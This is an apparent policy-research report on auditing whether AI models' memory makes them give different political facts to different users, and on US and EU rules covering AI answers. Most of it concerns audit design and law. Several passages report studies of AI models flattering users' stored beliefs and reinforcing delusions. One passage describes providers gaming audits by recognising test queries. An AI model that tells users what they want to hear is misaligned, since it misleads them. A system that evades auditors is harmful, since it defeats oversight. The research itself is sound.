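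The models did much better when the researchers gave them the two statements to compare. That suggests a simpler method, in which auditors write the factual core of each question as a checklist in advance. For the tariff question, the judge would answer questions such as "Does the answer report what happened to consumer prices?" and "Does it get the direction right?" Auditors could then compare how often each party's supporters receive each fact. If 90% of answers to Democrats mention consumer prices and 75% of answers to Republicans do, the omission gap is 15 percentage points. A checklist can't catch a misleading claim that nobody anticipated, so auditors would still need to read a sample of full answers.

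The EvoTrustRAG instructions drop hedges, so "tariffs raised prices" and "tariffs may have raised prices" could become the same claim. An auditor therefore needs to measure confidence separately, for example by having the judge record whether an answer presents each core fact as certain, likely or disputed. In *Who's Asking?*, Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025) similarly rate whether an answer cites sources and, separately, whether it acknowledges uncertainty.

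Akpinar and colleagues also score accuracy, using questions with known answers. For example, a school student and a conspiracy theorist each ask where the scientist Jürgen Aschoff studied medicine. Scoring accuracy can reveal that one group of users gets more wrong answers, whereas a similarity score shows only that the groups' answers differ.

### Where to get the answers

| Source of answers | Real product? | Real users? | Same question for everyone? | Main weakness |
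|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona tests | Usually not | No | Yes | Unrealistic descriptions of users |
| Simulated accounts | Yes | No | Yes | Short, artificial histories |
| Field audits | Yes | Yes | Yes | Volunteers may be unusual |
| Donated conversations | Yes | Yes | No | Few comparable answers |
| Provider logs | Yes | Yes | Only if the company reruns questions | Outsiders have to trust the company |

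Tests on a model outside the product are best for finding causes. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) describes an open-source system that lets researchers change a user's stored memories and hold everything else constant. In 3,000 trials with six models, Hagar kept the questions about the midterms and the search results the same. A memory favoring a publisher made that publisher 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to appear among the first three sources cited. A memory that the user distrusted mainstream media shifted citations politically to the right and raised citations of sources with misinformation or conspiracy theories by 6.3 percentage points. Since the search results were fixed, the models must have chosen differently among the same pages. But these memories were short and explicit, and the trials don't show how often real accounts contain similar ones.

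With simulated accounts, a regulator can test the real product without using real people's data. *FORGETMENOT* (2026), an audit of privacy risks in five commercial assistants, used software to control a web browser because the developer interfaces lacked long-term memory. The researchers still had to log in by hand and solve the puzzles that websites use to block bots. A regulator can also vary the accounts systematically. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) gives each simulated user an age, race, education level, city and one of nine political types. *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* (2026) set each bot's location and browser language and ran several copies of each, which helps isolate the effect of location.

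Simulated accounts can't easily reproduce years of ordinary use. When Hannák and colleagues varied the age, sex, income and browsing history of invented accounts, only location and being logged in had a measurable effect on search results. The other traits may not have mattered, or a month of artificial searches may have been too little for Google to learn from. Tests of an assistant with memory would leave the same doubt, because simulated accounts may have too little history to affect its answers.

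Field audits avoid this problem because real people bring their own histories, but such audits are harder to scale. Wang, Ho and Koyejo had participants copy and paste each question and answer, and limited the study to 13 questions because people dropped out of longer surveys. The Princeton audit used a browser extension to collect this data automatically. But people willing to install such an extension may differ from other users, and adding more volunteers wouldn't remove that bias.

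Donated conversations are poor evidence of divergence, because two donors rarely ask the same question on the same day. But the conversations do show what people ask and how they word it, so auditors could use them to write realistic questions for the other kinds of test.

Companies have the best data. They could rerun one question with the memories of 100,000 randomly chosen users, without showing anyone the answers, and count how often each core fact appears. But outside evaluators have to take companies' published usage data at face value, as Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues note in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026). A regulator could reduce this problem by choosing the questions itself and checking the company's results against a field audit. Wang, Ho and Koyejo want companies to give researchers anonymized user profiles, or synthetic ones with a similar distribution, which would make outside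 tests more realistic.

### Why developer access isn't enough

Most researchers test models through an application programming interface (API), which lets software send questions directly to a model. Testing this way is cheap and fast, but it skips much of what a company builds around the model, including hidden instructions, filters and memory. *Challenges of Auditing* (2026), a paper on health questions, explains that researchers can imitate some of these settings but can't fully recreate the consumer product.

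Kirgis and colleagues compared ChatGPT's API with its chat product by running 56 conversations of 20 turns each, in which a simulated user expressed delusional or conspiratorial ideas to ChatGPT-4o or ChatGPT-5. ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing a delusion, through the API as in the chat product. ChatGPT-5 showed more in the chat product, though the difference was smaller. Because the difference varies by model, an auditor can't apply a standard correction to API results. The researchers used temporary chats, so memory doesn't explain the difference.

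The gap also affects simple factual questions. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical questions to seven systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with memory off. Accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than in the chat products. Repeated answers to the same question matched in correctness 96.9% of the time through the API and 94.8% in the chat products.

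Repeated answers disagreed 5.2% of the time in the products and 3.1% through the API, so the products were about two thirds noisier. An auditor who measured the noise floor through the API but collected users' answers from the products would mistake some of that extra noise for personalization.

The researchers tried to close the gap by changing the API settings. Adding publicly circulated versions of the companies' hidden instructions brought repeat agreement close to the products' level but barely changed the accuracy gap. Changing the sampling settings did not significantly change accuracy. The API models may also have differed from those in the products, since companies don't usually disclose which version writes each answer.

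Wang, Ho and Koyejo found larger differences when real users used their own accounts. Asked to recommend companies, the models named Tesla in 93% of API answers but in 35% of the answers users got through their accounts. Some of that gap may come from the product rather than the user. Each participant asked each question only once, so the study didn't measure how much one account's answers vary by chance.

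### How many users does an audit need?

Suppose a regulator compares the average slant of answers to Democrats and Republicans. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of d standard deviations, at the usual 5% significance level, it needs about

*people per group ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 16 / d²*

Detecting a gap of 0.2 requires 400 people per party, and detecting a gap of 0.1 requires 1,600. A random sample of 1,600 people per party is about as informative for an assistant with a billion users as for one with a million.

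Comparing each person with themselves can reduce these numbers. Say the regulator wants to know whether memory shifts answers toward the user's party by 0.1 standard deviations. If it tested memory on one group and no memory on another, it would need 3,200 people in total. If each person instead supplies m answers with memory and m without, the total is about

*people in total ≈ 16 × (1 − ρ) / (m × d²)*

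where ρ is the correlation between two answers to the same person. With a correlation of 0.5, the audit needs 800 people if each gives one answer per setting, and 400 if each gives two. The saving comes from removing stable differences between people, such as the state they live in. The formula assumes that memory affects everyone equally. If it moves a few users a lot and most not at all, the audit needs more people.

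Like the Princeton audit, this design can't detect the effect of a user's name or rough location, so a regulator would still need to compare different users.

Detecting rare errors requires much larger samples. If an assistant gives one user in 1,000 the wrong election date, auditors must test about 3,000 accounts for a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once. This is a strong reason to have companies rerun questions on their own systems, where a test of 100,000 accounts would turn up about 100 cases.

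Testing many questions creates false alarms. At the 5% level, an audit of 100 questions would flag about five even if personalization had no effect. Wang, Baumann and colleagues addressed this with the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged results.

### Privacy, judges, updates and gaming

Even an answer about tariffs can reveal a user's illness or employer if the assistant draws on memory. The Princeton researchers let participants hide such details before sharing an answer. It would be safer to score answers on the participant's own computer and send the auditor only the checklist results. Small models may eventually be good enough to do the scoring. In Hossain and Karmaker's tests, training an 8-billion-parameter model for the task raised its scores by about 15 to 28 percentage points, though it still made many mistakes.

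Party membership is sensitive too. Volunteers can tell the auditor how they vote without telling the company. If the company had to use its own logs to report how answers differ by party, it might have to infer millions of users' politics, creating the profiles that people worry about.

AI judges make mistakes, and auditors can estimate how often by having people check a sample. Suppose a judge overlooks a fact in 10% of the answers that contain it and wrongly reports it in 5% of those that don't. A true omission gap of 20 percentage points between two groups of users would then appear as 17 (20 × (1 − 0.10 − 0.05)). Auditors can recover the true gap by dividing the measured one by 0.85, but only if the judge is equally accurate for both groups. If it misses more facts in simply worded answers, the audit will show a gap between users who prefer simple answers and everyone else even when none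 exists.

Human checkers also need clear instructions. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, two people's ratings of specific behaviours correlated at only 0.41, and each person agreed more closely with the AI judge than with the other person. Checkers would probably agree much more if asked whether an answer contains a particular figure than if asked how sycophantic it is.

Companies can change a model without announcing it. Kirgis and colleagues compared their October 2025 API results for ChatGPT-5 with another project's results from August. Harmful behaviours had outnumbered helpful ones by roughly ten to one in August, but by October the ratio had reversed. If an audit tested Democrats one week and Republicans the next, an update between the two tests could look like political bias. Wang, Baumann and colleagues avoided this by waiting until every session was ready, then sending the question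 to all of them within seconds. When that isn't possible, auditors can randomize the order of the tests, as Hagar does.

The audit's questions can affect later answers. Hannák and colleagues found that a Google search for "hawaii" changed the results of the next search if it came within about ten minutes. An assistant with memory might retain the auditor's election questions for much longer. Auditors should therefore vary the order of questions and delete the test conversations.

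A company could also cheat by giving stock answers to known test questions and personalizing everything else. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns of a similar trick, in which a dishonest provider recognizes an auditor's queries and sends them to a different model. Secret questions, worded like ordinary ones and sent from real accounts, would make this difficult. A company could also reduce divergence without cheating by giving everyone vague, useless answers, so an audit has to count the core facts in each answer as well as measure how much answers differ.

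### A workable audit

The following protocol would test one assistant in one country. The numbers are illustrative and assume two main parties.

1. An independent panel writes 40 questions about public affairs, based on ones people really ask. For each, it lists the core facts, the records that support them and how certain they are. Ten questions stay the same from one audit to the next to show trends, and the other 30 are new and secret.
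2. The auditor recruits 400 supporters of each party who already use the assistant, with a similar mix of ages, regions and levels of use. They report their politics only to the auditor.
3. A browser extension gives each person ten questions at random and asks each one four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. This produces 32,000 answers within a few days. Each question reaches about 100 people per party, enough to detect a fact that appears in 90% of one party's answers and 75% of the other's. For questions about a local election, the auditor compares only people in the same area.
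4. Two AI judges from different companies score the answers against the checklist without knowing the user's party or memory setting. People check a random sample from each party, along with every apparent contradiction.
5. The company reruns the same questions with the memories of 100,000 random users and reports only totals. The auditor compares these with the volunteers' results and investigates any large mismatch. This step depends on a legal right to demand the test.
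6. The auditor publishes the noise floor, the excess divergence and its margin of error, and the party gaps in omissions, errors and confidence. It also reports refusals.
7. If a gap exceeds a limit set before the audit, the auditor uses controlled tests like Hagar's to look for the cause. It repeats the field audit on the affected questions after the company makes a correction, and runs a smaller version after each major model update.

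## Can an assistant adapt to its user and keep its facts constant?

A company whose assistant failed an audit could switch personalization off, but users would lose the help they value. Several methods let an assistant adapt its style while still giving nearly everyone the same answer to a question with one right answer. None reliably controls which facts an assistant selects and stresses when answering an open question, such as what tariffs have done to the country.

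### Why personal and factual information get mixed up

A language model processes its prompt in layers. At each layer it represents the text as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. Adding the user's history to the prompt changes those numbers, and *When Personalization Misleads* writes the change as

*v = h(question, history) − h(question)*

If this change were at right angles to the direction that leads the model to the correct fact, the history could alter the tone without affecting the fact. At any other angle θ, the change has a component of ‖v‖ cos θ along the factual direction, where ‖v‖ is the length of the change. At 120 degrees, for example, this component is half as long as the change itself and moves the model away from the correct fact. The researchers call this overlap entanglement.

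In their test, the history changed the model's final layer more when the personalized answer was wrong than when it was right. This is weak evidence, because they averaged the changes over all the words of each answer, and a wrong answer contains different words from a right one whatever caused the mistake. *Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory* (Deng, 2026) offers more direct evidence, though only on facts about the user. Deng trained a small add-on to a model for each user's history, then switched off part of it. The model became 33 percentage points better at recognizing that a user had never mentioned something but 20 points worse at recalling what the user had said, so the same part of the add-on had been both helping and misleading the model.

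### Steering a model back to the facts

*When Personalization Misleads* introduces PFQABench, a set of 1,000 questions paired with 500 user histories, to measure the problem. Half the questions require the user's history to answer. The other half are general-knowledge questions that resemble the user's past conversations but can't be answered from them, so they are especially likely to mislead a personalized model.

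The researchers' remedy, factuality-preserving personalized steering, adjusts the hidden state while the model writes:

1. Developers run questions with and without the history and find the layer where the history most changes how likely the model considers the correct answer.
2. They train a simple classifier on that layer. It learns to tell cases where the history spoiled a factual answer from cases where the model needed the history, and gives each new question a risk score from 0 to 1.
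3. The program uses the score to adjust the hidden state. Hard steering subtracts *v* when the risk passes a threshold. Soft steering nudges the state toward the pattern typical of correct factual answers, or toward the personal pattern when the risk is low. Mixed steering is hard above the threshold and soft below it.

The researchers tested three small open models with four ways of supplying the history. Averaged over the twelve combinations, the accuracy was:

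| Method | Questions about the user | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 36.0% | 24.3% |
| Soft | 36.0% | 28.7% |
| Hard | 30.6% | 79.4% |
| Mixed | 34.7% | 78.9% |

Mixed steering more than tripled factual accuracy while reducing personalization only slightly. Soft steering alone barely helped, so nearly all of the gain came from removing the history's effect. The method therefore works mainly by detecting factual questions and ignoring memory when answering them. Detection was fairly easy here because the benchmark contains two distinct kinds of question. A question like "How will the tariffs affect my farm?" would probably be harder to classify because it is both personal and factual.

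Memory also does less harm in ordinary use than the accuracy before steering suggests, because the researchers' prompts told the models to answer "based on the relevant chat history", even when the history couldn't contain the answer. Their experiment with small models as students has a similar flaw, because they told the standard teachers to explain in detail, step by step, and the personalized teachers to answer concisely from the history. Some of the 10.5% loss in the students' accuracy may therefore come from shorter explanations.

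Steering requires access to a model's internal numbers. Developers have that access for their own models, but a company that rents a closed model through an API doesn't.

### Training a model to give every group the same truth

*TriAlign* (Nguyen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) changes the model itself. It defines universal truth consistency for objective questions, those with a widely accepted correct answer. Users from every social group should get that answer, in the style their group prefers.

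For training, eight copies of a model answer the same question, each for an invented user from a different group. Another model compares the answers and tells each copy where it disagrees with the others, and the copies revise their answers over up to four rounds. Each answer earns

*reward = correctness + a × fit with the preferred style − b × |correctness − average correctness of all eight|*

where correctness is 0 or 1, and *a* and *b* set the weight of each goal. If six of the eight answers are right, the average is 0.75, so each right answer loses 0.25*b* and each wrong one loses 0.75*b*. If all eight are wrong, nobody pays a penalty, so consistency alone would not be enough without the correctness term.

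The training objective also adds the logarithm of each group's total reward, so the same gain counts for more when a group is doing badly. Raising a group's total from 0.2 to 0.3 adds 0.41 to the logarithm, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds only 0.12. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the recorded answers, giving more weight to those that score well.

Tests of the method covered mathematics, stereotypes, general knowledge and common misconceptions. The averages below are for prompts that stated the user's preferred style. The gap is the average accuracy minus the lowest accuracy for any group.

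| Model | Accuracy | Gap | Fit with preferred style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 53.2% | 6.3 points | 70.4% |
| Two-stage prompting | 59.0% | 2.7 points | 37.7% |
| TriAlign | 73.5% | 3.3 points | 73.5% |

TriAlign lost no accuracy or personalization on any of the four tests. On general knowledge, the worst-served group's accuracy rose from 67% to 76%, but the gap barely narrowed, from 8.1 to 7.4 points. More than half of the average accuracy gain came from the stereotype test, and the training had included similar questions.

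We can learn little about politics from these results. The model had only 4 billion parameters, and the tests compared only six groups, defined by gender and social class. Nguyen and colleagues also trained the model on left-wing and right-wing users but didn't report how consistent its answers to them were. The model that judged correctness checked only the final conclusion, so an answer could leave out every fact its user might dislike and still earn full marks if its conclusion was correct.

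### Filtering or switching off memory

In the simplest design, the assistant ignores its memory whenever someone asks a civic question. This removes the stored political hints, but the user's name, rough location and wording can still influence the answer. The assistant also has to recognize civic questions, and some of them need personal information. A user who asks "Who is on my ballot?" would have to type an address that the assistant already has.

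A company could instead filter out only the harmful memories, but these are often relevant to the question. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a filter that kept only memories similar enough to the question. As the researchers tightened the filter, the share of test cases in which stored beliefs skewed the answer fell from 88% to 14%, but failures to use a helpful memory rose from 20% to 97%. Having a second model choose the relevant memories hardly changed sycophancy, which is unsurprising because a user's opinion of tariffs is highly relevant to a question about tariffs. The 88% may not apply to ordinary users, because the researchers searched for cases that made models fail. But they consider their sycophancy cases close to realistic use.

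Telling a model to use memory cautiously involves a similar trade-off. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that this instruction helped DeepSeek-V4-Flash most when a memory conflicted with evidence. In those cases, performance improved by 31.6% when the model could see the whole earlier conversation. But the instruction made useful personalization 13 to 21% worse. Asking the model "Are you sure?" lowered its performance overall.

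Changing how assistants store memories could also help. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, found that memory systems often store a user's misconception and drop the correction that came with it. They substantially reduced sycophancy with three small changes to a memory system, without making it worse at recalling facts. Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, sorted memories by area of life instead of giving the model one long list. Their best version reduced the influence of unrelated memories by 8.8% on average. Sorting would keep the memory of a speech for the county Republicans from affecting an answer about heat pumps, but probably not an answer about tariffs.

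### One question through a two-stage design

In a two-stage design, the assistant first drafts the factual core without using any user data, even in its web searches. It then rewrites that draft for the user. If the company stores the core and reuses it, everyone starts from the same text, so random sampling can't make the facts differ between users at the first stage either.

Suppose the core for "How have the tariffs affected the country?" has five facts of about 20 words each, all invented here:

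- Customs revenue rose.
- Consumer prices rose.
- Some factories opened.
- Farm exports fell after other countries retaliated.
- Economists disagree about the effect on total employment.

The assistant now adapts this core for the Iowa soybean grower, who likes short answers. If it keeps only three of the five facts, its memories of the farm and the Republican speech may influence which three it chooses. If it instead keeps all five and adds 80 words about soybeans, no fact is missing, but farm exports fill 100 of the 180 words, which raises their share of the answer from 20% to 56%.

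For the bicycle shop owner in Maine, the assistant might open with consumer prices and add a paragraph about imported parts. "Some factories opened" could become "only some factories opened", which barely changes the facts but makes the result sound disappointing. The disagreement among economists could become "there is no proof that the tariffs created jobs".

A second program could compare each finished answer with the core and send it back if a fact is missing or reversed. It would have more trouble detecting a shift in emphasis caused by a word like "only". The company could also print the five facts with the same wording and order for everyone, and put the material about soybeans or bicycle parts in a separate paragraph below. This would keep the emphasis within the core constant, but some users would skip to the part about themselves.

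In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, two-stage prompting roughly halved how well answers matched users' preferred style. Its effect on the gap between groups is less certain, because the paper reports almost identical accuracy figures for it on two quite different tests, possibly because of a copying error.

The wording of a question also makes it hard to keep the facts constant. Someone who asks whether the tariffs have "hurt working families" wants to know about prices and wages. The general core of facts about the tariffs would only partly answer that question, but a separate core for it would let the user's framing influence which facts they get.

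### Using the same sources for everyone

An assistant could also retrieve its facts from one approved set of sources, but this helps only if the model follows those sources. In Hagar's trials, memories changed which pages the models cited even though the search results stayed the same.

Weaker models may also rely on a memory over the evidence. In one memory system that Xiang and colleagues tested, Qwen3-8B always received both the relevant evidence and a conflicting user preference, but it answered correctly in only 26% of cases. The more capable DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered correctly in 83% with the same system, so better models may solve much of this problem.

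A product can direct users to simple civic facts without relying on the model. When users in the United States ask about registration, polling places or election dates, Claude displays a banner that directs them to TurboVote, a nonpartisan voting service. What the assistant remembers about a user can't change the banner, but the model still writes the answer that appears with it.

### What developers aim for and what they test

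The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a model may infer what tone or style a user wants, but should depart from its defaults on truthfulness and objectivity only if someone explicitly asks. Under this policy, an assistant's memory that a user drafted Democratic leaflets shouldn't change what it tells that user about tariffs. The small partisan shift in the Princeton audit, if confirmed, would conflict with OpenAI's aim.

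However, OpenAI describes the Spec as a target that its models don't yet fully meet. The Spec also covers the model rather than the whole product, which includes memory and custom instructions.

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) mostly gives Claude considerations to weigh rather than fixed rules to follow. According to Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), the company trains Claude to treat different political viewpoints with equal depth, engagement and rigour. Like the fairness doctrine, this standard requires balance between views but not consistency between users.

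Anthropic's political-bias evaluation measures the same kind of balance by giving Claude prompts that express views from across the political spectrum and checking whether the responses are equally thorough. In April, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 96%. Anthropic also tested whether the models searched the web for current information when asked more than 200 questions about the midterms, each worded three ways. Opus 4.7 searched 92% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 searched 95% of the time.

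Both evaluations vary the prompt rather than the user. A prompt defending a tax cut hints at its author's politics, but it also asks for something different from a prompt attacking one. The scores therefore can't show whether a Democrat and a Republican get the same facts when they ask the same question. OpenAI has also published an evaluation suite that checks its models against the Spec with a small number of example scenarios. Neither company's post describes a test that keeps the question fixed and changes the stored memories about the user.

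Political pressure may partly explain the focus on balance. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic publicized its work on even-handedness as the Trump administration stepped up its campaign against "woke AI", a complaint about political slant rather than about users getting different answers. Each company could easily add a consistency test by running each of its existing factual prompts several times with a memory that the user is a Democrat, several times with a memory that the user is a Republican, and several times with no memory.

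### Which differences can a company control now?

| Difference | Can a company control it? | Best available method |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | Largely, when a question has a settled answer | Check each answer against a stored core |
| Sources | Yes, if software attaches the links | Show everyone the same list |
| Selection | Largely, when someone has listed the core facts in advance | Send back answers that omit one |
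| Confidence | Partly | Give each uncertain claim a fixed wording |
| Emphasis | Not without giving up much of the personalization | Fix the order and length of the core |

None of these studies tests a complete system on political questions with real users, so these judgements rest partly on how the designs work. Fixed wording for uncertain claims seems the least proven, since neither steering nor TriAlign measures confidence separately.

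The work of writing cores also limits control over the selection of facts. Experts could write cores for election procedures and a few hundred common questions, but not for every question about this morning's news. A model could draft the rest, but any slant in its choice of facts for each core would then reach every user.

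## What do current American and European rules demand of AI answers?

No American or European rule discussed here requires an assistant to give every user the same facts. American officials have focused on political bias, through a proposed consumer protection policy and conditions on the models that federal agencies buy. European law addresses personalization more directly, but it mainly gives users a choice and requires large companies to study the risks.

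| Rule | Main demand | Status | Differences between users? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC policy statement | No undisclosed steering of answers | Proposed July 2026 | Only indirectly |
| US federal purchasing rules | Truthful, politically neutral models | Agencies must follow them; contract clause proposed June 2026 | No |
| Senator Blackburn's draft bill | Yearly audits for political discrimination | Discussion draft, March 2026 | Possibly |
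| EU Digital Services Act | An option without profiling; yearly risk assessments | In force | Partly |
| EU AI Act | Disclosure that the user is talking to AI; limits on manipulation | Taking effect in stages | Only in extreme cases |
| German Interstate Media Treaty | Published selection criteria; fair treatment of news outlets | In force since 2020 | No |

### The FTC's theory of deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. Under its usual test, a company deceives consumers if its claims, omissions or practices are likely to mislead a reasonable person about something that affects their choices. The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026, 91 Fed. Reg. 41,638) would apply that test to how companies design their models.

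The FTC argues that AI companies have promised, openly or by implication, that their systems aim for the best output that technology and resources allow, and consumers have come to expect this. A company that steers its system towards goals that users neither requested nor expect is therefore likely to deceive them, unless it tells them clearly. *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, gives the FTC's example of a developer who secretly trains a model to distort factual answers to correct "historical injustices". Hallucinations, the false statements that models produce because of technical limits, don't count as steering, but a company that misrepresents how often they occur could still break the law.

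A company can avoid liability by disclosing what its model is designed to do. *Comments of TechFreedom* (Szóka, Jung and Boulton, 2026) quotes the FTC's standard that the disclosure should "dispel the notion that the system is designed to give the best answer possible". According to Arnold & Porter, a disclosure may not be enough if it is buried in the terms of service, or if it is made only once and later marketing obscures it.

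The proposal originated in Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed on December 11, 2025. It directed the FTC to explain how Section 5 overrides state laws that make companies alter "truthful outputs". Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* notes that the order set a 90-day deadline. The FTC took until July 1, almost four months past the deadline, and its commissioners then approved the request for comments 2 to 0 (FTC, 2026).

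The order's main example was Colorado, whose AI law had banned "algorithmic discrimination", such as outputs that could lead to worse decisions on jobs or loans for people of a particular race. The FTC reasons that a company might distort its outputs to comply with such a law and hide the distortion. It concludes that federal law displaces any state law that requires such deception. Colorado had already repealed the ban by the time of the proposal, according to News From The States. The FTC argues that the revised law raises similar concerns, because it may make developers liable when their customers discriminate.

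The FTC's claim to override state law looks weak. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation point out in *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026) that the FTC has identified no state law that requires deception. A company could change its outputs to comply with Colorado law and tell its users, which would satisfy both governments. Bilal Sayyed, a former head of the FTC's policy planning office, makes the same argument in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement* (2026), despite supporting several of the proposal's principles. The FTC could reply that state laws obstruct federal policy by encouraging changes that are hard to disclose, but a court would have to decide that for itself because a policy statement doesn't have the force of law.

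### Could the FTC's theory cover personalization?

The FTC was concerned with the politics of AI companies rather than those of their users. Its theory would apply if a company secretly trained its assistant to give everyone the same distorted history. It applies poorly to the accidental effects of memory, because the FTC is concerned with intentional steering. The FTC also believes that users trust an assistant to give "an answer tailored specifically to their objectives", which would make tailoring part of what the company promised.

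The FTC might still win a case against a company that knowingly trained its assistant to agree with people so that they would keep using it. Few users ask an assistant to agree with them, and the FTC considers a company's motives irrelevant. But the FTC would have to prove that users expect an assistant to give them the same facts as everyone else.

The FTC has little evidence about what users expect. Its main figure is that more than 90% of the time, consumers accept AI answers without checking them. Szóka and colleagues trace this figure to an Anthropic report in which 8.7% of users checked important facts in their conversations with Claude. People may fail to check because they are busy, and the figure presumably misses anyone who looked up a fact in another window. A survey of whether people think their neighbours would get the same facts would be much more useful for a case about personalization.

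### Can the FTC police accuracy without policing speech?

TechFreedom, a technology policy think tank, argues that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can't police the answers that AI assistants usually give. Szóka and colleagues distinguish such answers from commercial speech, which proposes a sale, and say the FTC has policed only commercial speech. In 1922 the *Encyclopedia Americana* promised accuracy without political bias "of any kind", and Szóka and colleagues think the FTC could not have enforced even that. In 2004 the agency's chairman declined to investigate Fox News over its slogan "Fair and Balanced", because there was no way to test the slogan without judging the news itself.

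The FTC brought a case against Agora Financial, which sold a book about diabetes. A federal court declined to judge the book's medical theories but found two actionable claims in its advertising. Agora had said that its method had nothing to do with changing the reader's diet, although part of the method was entirely about diet. It had also said that the method was scientifically proven to reverse diabetes in 28 days, but there was no evidence of a test showing this.

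This distinction could help a regulator if a company advertised that memory never changes the facts in an answer. An auditor could test that claim by asking the same questions with different memories. Sayyed would limit the FTC's theory to verifiable claims of this kind, such as a claim that a system did not use specified data. A slogan like Grok's "truth-seeking AI companion" is too vague to test, and lawyers would probably call it puffery.

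Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation add that there is no neutral version of a model for the FTC to restore. A model is a poor assistant after only its initial training, and developers make it useful by choosing which behaviours to reward. The three groups compare the proposal to an agency telling newspapers to change their editorial practices or print a prominent disclaimer. This is a good argument about emphasis and tone, but a weaker one about simple facts, since the groups accept that an individual factual claim in an answer can be accurate or inaccurate.

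The three groups also call the proposal a prior restraint, meaning it would suppress speech before anyone has ruled it unlawful. They rely on *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), in which the Supreme Court stopped a Rhode Island commission from pressuring booksellers with informal warnings. But that commission listed particular books, and police visited a distributor to check what it had done about them. The FTC hasn't named any answers that companies must remove, so the comparison seems strained.

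The groups' complaint about one-sidedness is stronger, and Sayyed shares it. The FTC's examples of distortion involve "equity" and "left-wing ideology", but it exempts some safety refusals that also keep users from getting what they want. The groups warn that a future commission could use the same power against answers about climate science or vaccines. In *Moody*, the Supreme Court had already rejected government attempts to "un-bias" private speech.

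Szóka and colleagues would leave bias to the market, because users can ask several assistants the same question and compare the answers. This can reveal differences between assistants, but not differences in what one assistant tells different users.

### What can the government make companies disclose?

The FTC's disclaimer route raises a separate constitutional question, because the First Amendment also protects a right not to speak. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court let Ohio discipline a lawyer whose advertisement said that clients who lost would owe no legal fees but didn't mention that they might still owe court costs. Under *Zauderer*, the government can require a business to include "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about its services if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and isn't unjustified or unduly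 burdensome.

*National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (2018), usually called *NIFLA*, limited that leniency. California required licensed pregnancy clinics, many of them opposed to abortion, to post a notice about free or cheap state services that included abortion. The Supreme Court ruled that *Zauderer* didn't apply, because the notice concerned the state's services rather than the clinics' own, and because abortion was a controversial topic. California also required unlicensed centres to tell people that they had no medical licence. The Court found this requirement unduly burdensome, partly because California had shown only a hypothetical need for it.

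When a required statement falls outside *Zauderer*, courts apply a stricter test, which usually requires the government to show that the requirement is narrowly designed to serve an important interest. Szóka and colleagues think the FTC's disclaimer would fail that test. A developer that shapes its model's answers presumably believes the changes improve them, so whether they are still the best answers is a matter of opinion. Sayyed thinks the FTC could avoid the problem by accepting any accurate, factual description of what a system is designed to do.

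The FTC could respond that it isn't compelling anyone to speak, since a company can stop the steering or stop making the promise. But the FTC infers the promise from a whole industry's marketing, including slogans such as "Meet your thinking partner", so a company would have trouble withdrawing a promise it never explicitly made.

Under these tests, a rule requiring the disclosure "This answer used your earlier conversations" would be much safer than one requiring "This answer favours your party." The first states a fact about the company's own product that few people would dispute, while the second requires a political judgement. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked a California requirement that social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech and misinformation, because it made them express opinions on contested subjects. Audit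 results would fall somewhere in between. The share of each party's supporters who received a particular fact is a number, but a company could object to the auditor's choice of facts.

### Who supports the proposal?

Most of the support in the published comments is partial. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) comes closest to endorsing the proposal, calling it "an important step". The foundation wants the final version to also require companies to tell users when an answer relies on media controlled by hostile governments. But Leah Siskind, a senior fellow at the foundation, doubted the proposal's legal basis in an interview with CyberScoop and saw it as a power struggle with the states.

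Groups that favour lighter regulation are divided over the two halves of the FTC's proposed policy statement on AI accuracy. The R Street Institute, in *R Street Comment on FTC “Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy”* (2026), shares the FTC's worry about a patchwork of state laws and says more than 1,800 AI proposals are pending across the country, but it opposes federal policing of AI output. The Cato Institute agrees that state laws raise free speech issues and urges the FTC to use its own powers sparingly. The Washington Legal Foundation, in *WLF Urges FTC to Withdraw Unconstitutional “Ideological Bias” Proposal* (2026), wants the agency to drop the proposal.

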